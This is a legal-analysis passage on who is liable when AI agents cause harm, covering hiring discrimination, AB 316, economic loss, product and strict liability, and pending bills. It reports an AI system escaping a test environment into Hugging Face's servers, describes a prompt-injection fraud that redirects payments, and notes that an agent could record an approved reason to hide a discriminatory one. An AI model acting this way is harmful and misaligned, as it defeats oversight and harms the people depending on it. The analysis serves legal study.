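Chang's discussion of *Walters v. OpenAI* shows why the later choices matter. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. The journalist realized within about 90 minutes that it was false, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Chang argues that the journalist remained the decision-maker because he chose the prompt and judged the answer. Brightwater's candidates, by contrast, receive their rejections before anyone has reviewed the decision.

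If the vendor built in the rule, the first-step limit on liability no longer protects it as it protected CoreLogic, because the software applies the vendor's rule and the rejection follows directly. The vendor could argue that Brightwater's decision to start the AI agent was the intervening step. But every customer starts the product it buys, so accepting that argument would exempt all vendors, which the Second Circuit refused to do.

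If Brightwater wrote the rule, the criterion came from the customer, as it did in CoreLogic's housing case. That would probably protect the vendor from a similar claim, even though its own software sent the rejections.

If the AI agent adopted the rule, the vendor could argue that the software's unpredictable act was a superseding cause, meaning one that breaks the causal link between the product and the harm. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, the Supreme Court used a definition that requires such a cause to be independent in origin and unforeseeable. The vendor would have trouble showing independent origin, since it built the AI agent and Brightwater set it to work.

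Whether the act was foreseeable depends on how precisely a court describes it. Probably nobody predicted a six-month limit on career breaks, but a vendor that advertises an AI agent able to work out who would make a good dispatcher can expect it to develop criteria, some of which will disadvantage women. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Applied strictly, a foreseeability requirement would give vendors of less predictable products a stronger defense. Kolt doubts that the requirement suits AI agents at all, because their behavior is so hard to predict.

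### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from asserting as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm, which rules out one version of the vendor's argument. The law firm LCW expects the rule to apply to employers whose AI tools harm applicants (*AB 316 Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI*).

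Tort law can excuse a defendant when an independent force causes the harm, and supporters of a California bill feared that companies would present their own AI software as that force. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the bill as largely preemptive, because no court had yet tested this defense. It gives the example of a company that skips recommended tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up and injures a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian can win by proving that the company designed or tested the software badly, even though the AI "decided" to accelerate.

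The ban is narrow, since defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The analysis describes the bill as an attempt to foreclose the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the statute expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability amounts to the banned defense.

The vendor in the Brightwater example could not win simply by telling a California jury that the AI agent invented the rule. It could still argue that it had run thousands of simulated searches without seeing such a rule, and that Brightwater's vague instructions were mostly to blame. The jury would then weigh the companies' own conduct, which seems to be the law's main practical effect. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability, or liability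 without fault. That objection does not account for the defenses the Senate amendments spelled out, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

AB 316 would mostly affect state-law claims, since federal law governs causation in a Title VII case. It also does not determine whether the vendor or Brightwater is liable, because it bars both from using the same defense.

### Putting a person back into the process

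Brightwater could have a manager approve the 900 rejections before the AI agent sends them. This would take 18 minutes at 1.2 seconds each, the reported average for Cigna's doctors, or 75 hours at five minutes each. If courts applied the *Staub* standard to software, the faster review would give neither company much of a defense, because the manager would have no time to find an independent reason for each rejection.

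Even a careful review could fail, because an AI agent that conducts interviews also creates the record that the manager reads. The charge against Mikhail Arroyo was in a Pennsylvania court file that existed before anyone used CrimSAFE, but the chat transcripts exist only because the AI agent asked the questions. Suppose the agent asked returning parents mostly about their career breaks and everyone else about dispatching. A manager who read every word would reasonably conclude from the transcripts that the returning parents knew less about the job.

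Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to keep detailed records and can read the agents' reasoning steps, although those steps may not reflect how an agent reached its answer. An agent might therefore log "weak communication" when a career break affected its decision.

Repeating the task would give better evidence. The vendor could run the same 1,000 candidates through the AI agent with the career breaks removed from their resumes. If women then passed at about the same rate as men, the breaks would explain most of the difference. Nobody can repeat a human recruiter's week of screening in this way. The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup's age limit ran a similar test on her own application, but Brightwater's vendor could do it for every candidate before any rejections went out.

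### Is existing law enough?

There is a strong argument that courts already have the rules they need. Rivers decided the Air Canada chatbot case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, and Lin relied on the definition of an employer in a 1964 statute. In the Brightwater example, the women have a claim against the employer no matter who wrote the rule, and they do not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. They probably also have a claim against the vendor if its product supplied the rule. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as legal agents for decades without collapsing.

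Rules written for AI have not always lasted either, and Colorado repealed its first AI law. The legal scholar Dickinson opposes attempts to "future proof" the law. He compares AI with the printing press and the elevator, and argues that it is more important to keep the law from harming the future than to strengthen it in advance.

Desai and Riedl add that agency law mostly punishes human agents after a betrayal, whereas software can prevent some wrongs from happening. AI agents act on other systems largely through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are controlled connections that accept only certain requests. Brightwater's applicant database could refuse to record a rejection unless the AI agent supplied a reason from an approved list. This would stop the agent from openly rejecting applicants for career breaks, but it could still do so while recording an approved reason. Desai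 and Riedl also find that current AI design lacks a counterpart to the human agent's duty of loyalty, and they want developers to build one in.

Existing law looks least adequate when nobody wrote the rule and several companies contributed to the AI agent. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it for recruiting, and Brightwater gave it the instructions. Each can blame the others. Ayres and Balkin would give each company duties that match its role, as product-liability law does for manufacturers and suppliers. Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Here, both tests point mainly to the vendor, which could have tested the AI agent on every customer's searches. Brightwater would keep some responsibility because it could have paused after the first 100 rejections and compared the results for men and women.

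Borrowing more from agency law could have side effects. A human agent with special skills must use them, so Kolt considers a similar rule that would hold an AI agent built for one field to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. A recruiting vendor would then owe more care than the maker of a general assistant that Brightwater had told to recruit. Kolt worries that the largest developers would avoid specialized products and leave them to companies with less money to make them safe.

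Some scholars expect that more autonomous AI will eventually require new rules. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, accepted that machines were instruments of the people and companies behind them, but suggested that fully autonomous machines might be different. *Law-Following AI* notes that law has always addressed its commands to humans, and proposes designing AI agents to obey those laws themselves. An agent built that way might have refused to apply Brightwater's limit on career breaks, but only if it could recognize that the neutral-looking rule had an unlawful effect.

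The argument that existing law is enough relies heavily on disparate impact. If the vendor had tested its product thoroughly and Brightwater had given sensible instructions, the rejected women would probably lose a negligence claim. Their disparate-impact claim would survive because it does not require carelessness. But federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing such claims, so the women would have to discover the rule and prove its effect themselves.

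## Which harms by AI agents would these rulings not reach?

The women whom Brightwater's AI agent rejected at least have a claim under Title VII. The other plaintiffs described so far also had a specific legal right to rely on. Derek Mobley is suing under laws against age, race and disability discrimination. UnitedHealth's patients had a contract that promised decisions by clinicians. Sergio Ramirez sued over a false consumer report, and Michigan's claimants had a constitutional right to notice and a hearing.

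AI agents also do work that doesn't involve choosing among people, such as buying goods, moving money and changing files. Someone harmed by that work may have no discrimination claim, no contract and no report to dispute, and the Constitution rarely helps against a private company. They usually have to sue for negligence and prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

### Why negligence claims over lost money often fail

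Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but under the economic loss rule it generally does not compensate them for a loss that is only financial. The classic American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller and the firm that had chartered the ship lost two weeks' use of it. The Supreme Court held that the charterer could not recover damages because it had only a contract to use the ship.

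The usual reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without an obvious limit. A gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months from October 2015. Thousands of residents left, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. It saw no workable way to decide which of the many people who had lost income should be paid.

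The rule has exceptions. A lawyer can owe a client a duty to protect the client's money, and Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt accurate information because he was its customer. People can also recover financial losses caused by fraud. Legislatures can create further exceptions. Title VII, for example, allows courts to award back pay for the financial loss of a job, so the rule has hardly come up in the screening cases.

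### A stranger's computer system

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had left a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tucker (2026) describes this and later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. If Hugging Face or another outside company sued to recover its costs, the developer would be the most obvious defendant. A developer testing its own model is also the deployer, so it cannot point to a customer's choices as CoreLogic did. The company might also sue a contractor that ran the test environment. If a similar incident happened after a model's release, it could sue the customer that had set the task.

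The outside company may have paid specialists to investigate, rebuilt its systems and lost customers, but no one owes it a duty that covers this kind of loss. Ruined equipment would count as property damage, but courts disagree about whether damaged data would. In a 2000 insurance case, a federal judge in Arizona held that a power cut had physically damaged computers by erasing their programming. In a 2003 insurance case, the Fourth Circuit held that data and software are not tangible property. A company that found nothing damaged and paid only for the investigation would have a weaker negligence claim.

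Victims of ordinary hacking have met the same obstacle. After hackers stole the details of about 2.4 million payment cards from the grocery chain Schnucks, banks sued the chain for the cost of replacing the cards. The Seventh Circuit rejected their claims in 2018, partly because contracts within the card networks already allocated such losses. An outside company whose systems an AI agent enters may have no such contract with the agent's developer.

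The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, covers the cost of responding to an intrusion if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally. If an AI agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case, a company whose computer was accessed would need to find a person who intended the access, and engineers running a test may not have intended it. The Act also bars civil suits for negligent software design. Johnson (2026) concludes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may have no clear-cut answer. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

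Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a comparison to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for what the tiger does, because the owner knew what it could do. The comparison supports a stricter rule than the one Nelson described, since the owner of a wild animal traditionally has to pay for the injuries it causes even after locking the cage with great care. But courts have not extended that rule to software, and it was made for physical injuries.

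A public-interest law nonprofit, not Hugging Face, has sued OpenAI in California over the July incident. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI already knew hundreds of its AI agents were out of control. Proving that would strengthen any negligence claim, but the nonprofit must also show that state law lets it sue over an attack on someone else.

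### A ruinous purchase by the user's own AI agent

A café owner might ask an AI agent to reorder 40 bags of coffee, and the agent might order 40 pallets for $38,000 from a wholesaler that accepts no returns. The owner could try to cancel the purchase or sue the agent's vendor.

The wholesaler can point to the laws that attribute an electronic agent's contracts to its user. The 1999 model law behind most of them lets people cancel some mistaken orders, but only when a person makes the error while dealing with somebody else's software, and here Okafor's own software made it. Older contract law would let him cancel if the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. A sales clerk who saw a small café order 40 pallets should probably have suspected a mistake.

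His position is worse if the wholesaler's software accepted the order in a second. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades between programs on a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault at the exchange, one program sold at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court ruled against the exchange. Most of the judges asked what the person who wrote the seller's program had known, and found that he had not known the buyers would be trading under a mistake. An American court might reason differently, but if no employee had seen the order, it would also have trouble finding a person who knew of the mistake.

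Okafor has a contract with the agent's vendor, but it may not contain the promise he needs. If the vendor copied the screening companies' terms, it promised no particular accuracy and capped its liability at a year's fees, which is $240 at $20 a month. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because courts apply the economic loss rule most firmly when the parties could have settled the risk in their contract. Card rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorized purchases, but Okafor had given the AI agent permission to buy.

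### Three AI agents and one power supply

In a hypothetical cold-storage building, three companies each use an AI agent to run their freezers when electricity is cheapest. One night all three agents choose 2 a.m., and each company's freezers draw 100 kilowatts. A fish importer there uses no AI and is drawing another 60. The total of 360 exceeds the building's 300-kilowatt limit, so the power cuts off and $90,000 worth of the importer's fish thaws.

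The fish is property, so the economic loss rule does not apply. The importer can also show that each agent was a cause, because two agents and the importer would have drawn only 260 kilowatts. It will have more trouble showing that anyone was careless, because each agent's schedule was sensible and drawing 100 kilowatts was safe unless the others drew the same amount at the same time.

The importer could sue the three tenants, the agents' vendors or the landlord. The landlord is a promising defendant because it knew the building's limit and has a contract with every tenant, although the lease may exclude such losses. If one vendor supplied all three agents, it should have expected identical software to respond the same way to the same prices. Three separate vendors could each say they knew nothing about the others' products.

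Something like this happened in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million on Amazon. One program always charged slightly less than its rival, and the other always charged about 27% more. Either rule would have been harmless against an ordinary competitor.

Courts can help plaintiffs who cannot say which of several defendants hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. But both hunters had been careless, and the importer cannot yet show that anyone was in its case. To show that, it would need records from several companies, including records of what each knew about the others' freezers.

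### When a web page or message misleads the AI agent

Credit-reporting law gives data sources some duties, but the author of a web page usually owes no duty to a stranger whose AI agent reads it. Suppose a fraudster plants text on a supplier's page telling AI agents to send payments to a new account, and Okafor's agent reads it and sends $9,000. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.

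The fraudster is liable for fraud, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. An author who made an honest mistake, such as leaving an old account number on the page, would be easier to find but harder to hold liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a published guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Someone who posts free information online for the public would also have a strong defense, and Section 230 would usually protect the website hosting it.

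That leaves the agent's vendor and its user. A Sixth Circuit case about a human victim of the same kind of fraud, *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), suggests how to divide the loss. One car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another and wired about $736,000 to a hacker, following emails the hacker had sent from the seller's account. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer had been careless, with the loss to be divided according to fault.

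In the case of Okafor's $9,000, this approach would hold the vendor responsible for the agent's failure to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads, because only the vendor can fix that. Okafor would be responsible for the limits he set, since he could have required his own approval for payments to new accounts. If the fraud also harmed an outsider, such as a customer whose deposit the agent sent away, the outsider should be able to sue Okafor, who could then pursue the vendor. But the vendor's contract might bar him from recovering much, and an outsider who suffered only a financial loss might have no negligence claim against the vendor.

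### Product liability and the EU's new directive

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer they have no contract with. The law makes manufacturers pay for some defects even if they were careful. But American plaintiffs who challenge a product's design usually have to prove that the manufacturer could have chosen a reasonable, safer alternative. The cold-storage importer might be able to prove this, since the vendor could have made each agent start its freezers at a slightly different time.

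American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which product liability does not apply. That is changing in personal injury cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over a chatbot app that she blamed for her son's death. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold or distributed the system, unless the design was "manifestly" unreasonable, according to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki. That wording fits Okafor's purchase better than the 2026 incidents, because a developer testing a model may not have sold or distributed it.

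The EU's revised directive on defective products covers software marketed after December 9, 2026. Under it, a claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely to exist.

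These rules on proof would help many victims of AI agents, but the directive lets only individuals claim, and it does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. Hugging Face, the café and the fish importer would get nothing under it. A private person whose AI agent deleted family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

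Courts already apply strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to apply strict liability to AI developers at a hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also argued that civil courts could already hold developers accountable through the Federal Trade Commission's powers and state tort law.

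The argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of an activity companies do, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose that for each customer, an unsupervised AI agent earns its vendor $30 a month and costs strangers an average of $50 a month, despite every reasonable precaution. A careful vendor owes the strangers nothing under negligence law, so it keeps selling the agent. Under strict liability it would lose $20 a month on each customer, so it would have to raise its price, add supervision or withdraw the product.

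The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a strict liability bill for state legislatures. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Only developers of the most advanced models would be liable, not the companies that use them, and the bill would void contracts that make somebody else cover the developer's losses. But it applies only to catastrophic harm, so it would almost certainly not cover ordinary losses such as a flooded inbox, 40 pallets of coffee or a room of thawed fish. Legislators would have to extend it to those losses, where the case for strict liability is more disputed.

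Compulsory insurance helps victims when a defendant cannot pay. Most American states require drivers to carry it so that people they injure can collect something. Insurers also have a reason to charge careless companies more. However, liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it would not give Okafor or Hugging Face a claim.

Insurers may not want to cover AI agents either, since several are already excluding AI from ordinary policies. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that the leading AI companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Each company would then lose money from the others' mistakes and have a reason to watch them. American nuclear operators already share a pool for large accidents, although Congress also capped their liability.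 The AI companies might set themselves lenient standards, and the arrangement might leave out smaller companies that build agents on other companies' models.

### Bills that would let outsiders sue the developer

The SAFE AI Act is the proposal that comes closest to addressing Hugging Face's problem. Three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of it on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. To hold a developer liable, an outside company would not need to find an engineer who intended the intrusion.

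The fish importer would also be a third party, although a court would still have to divide its loss among as many as three developers. Okafor was the AI agent's user, so the provision would probably not help him. The provision's value to any of them would depend on whether the final text covers purely financial losses. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, emphasizes civil penalties instead. These normally go to the government, so they could punish a developer without compensating the company it harmed.

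Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Roll Call, Hawley said the bill would hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness means more than a mistake, so a developer that misconfigured one test might escape liability, but a developer that ignored earlier warnings would be less likely to.

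The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). They would then owe an outside company the duty that is now missing, but the company would still have to prove they were careless.

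None of these proposals is law. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. In October the government's AI task force told developers to "remedy any and all harm" after incidents, but its statement did not create a right to sue. Relying on lawsuits works poorly when the people harmed have no clear claim to bring.

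### Objections and replies

Businesses object that broader liability would discourage useful products. According to VentureBeat's *RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that unclear rules already deter investment. She proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, filed in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

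The objection has some force because vendors collect only part of the benefit their products bring. If they had to pay for all of the harm, they might abandon products that do more good than harm overall. But if the vendor is not liable, the loss falls on the fish importer, who had no say in how the AI agents worked and earned nothing from them. Capped liability backed by insurance would keep the vendor's exposure predictable while still compensating most victims. A disclosure rule like the Illinois bill's would give outsiders information, but it would not let them recover losses caused by ordinary carelessness.

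Strict liability also leaves a problem of proof, because a victim who no longer has to show carelessness must still connect the harm to a particular AI agent, and the logs usually belong to the defendants. The EU's presumptions address this problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers should document their work thoroughly, partly because transparency lowers the legal exposure of responsible companies. Roll Call reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended at the September hearing that developers preserve their agents' reasoning records. Those records can be misleading, so a court would also want logs of the agents' actions.

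Tougher liability could also make evidence scarcer. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the developers' own disclosures, and a company that expects to pay damages for each incident has a reason not to disclose it. Lawmakers would therefore need to pair liability with mandatory reporting and make the penalty for hiding an incident larger than the likely damages. The SAFE AI Act outline includes incident reporting.

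Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download and run them, and their developer cannot monitor users or recall copies. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would still make the developer of an advanced model pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of it for five years after release. Critics can fairly object that a stranger might remove the model's safeguards and leave the developer liable, and that some developers would stop publishing their models. Supporters can reply that the developer chose to release the model irreversibly, knowing that people would modify it.

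A separate product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute would excuse a developer if a third party had altered its model substantially and unforeseeably. This defense might rarely apply, because people remove safeguards so often that a developer should expect it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a paid product is liable for defects in it. The EU rule seems better for ordinary losses, because the victim can sue a business that profits from the AI agent and can test it before selling it. It would not help someone harmed by an anonymous person running a modified model at home. Even under the bill's stricter rule, American courts could struggle to collect from a foreign developer.
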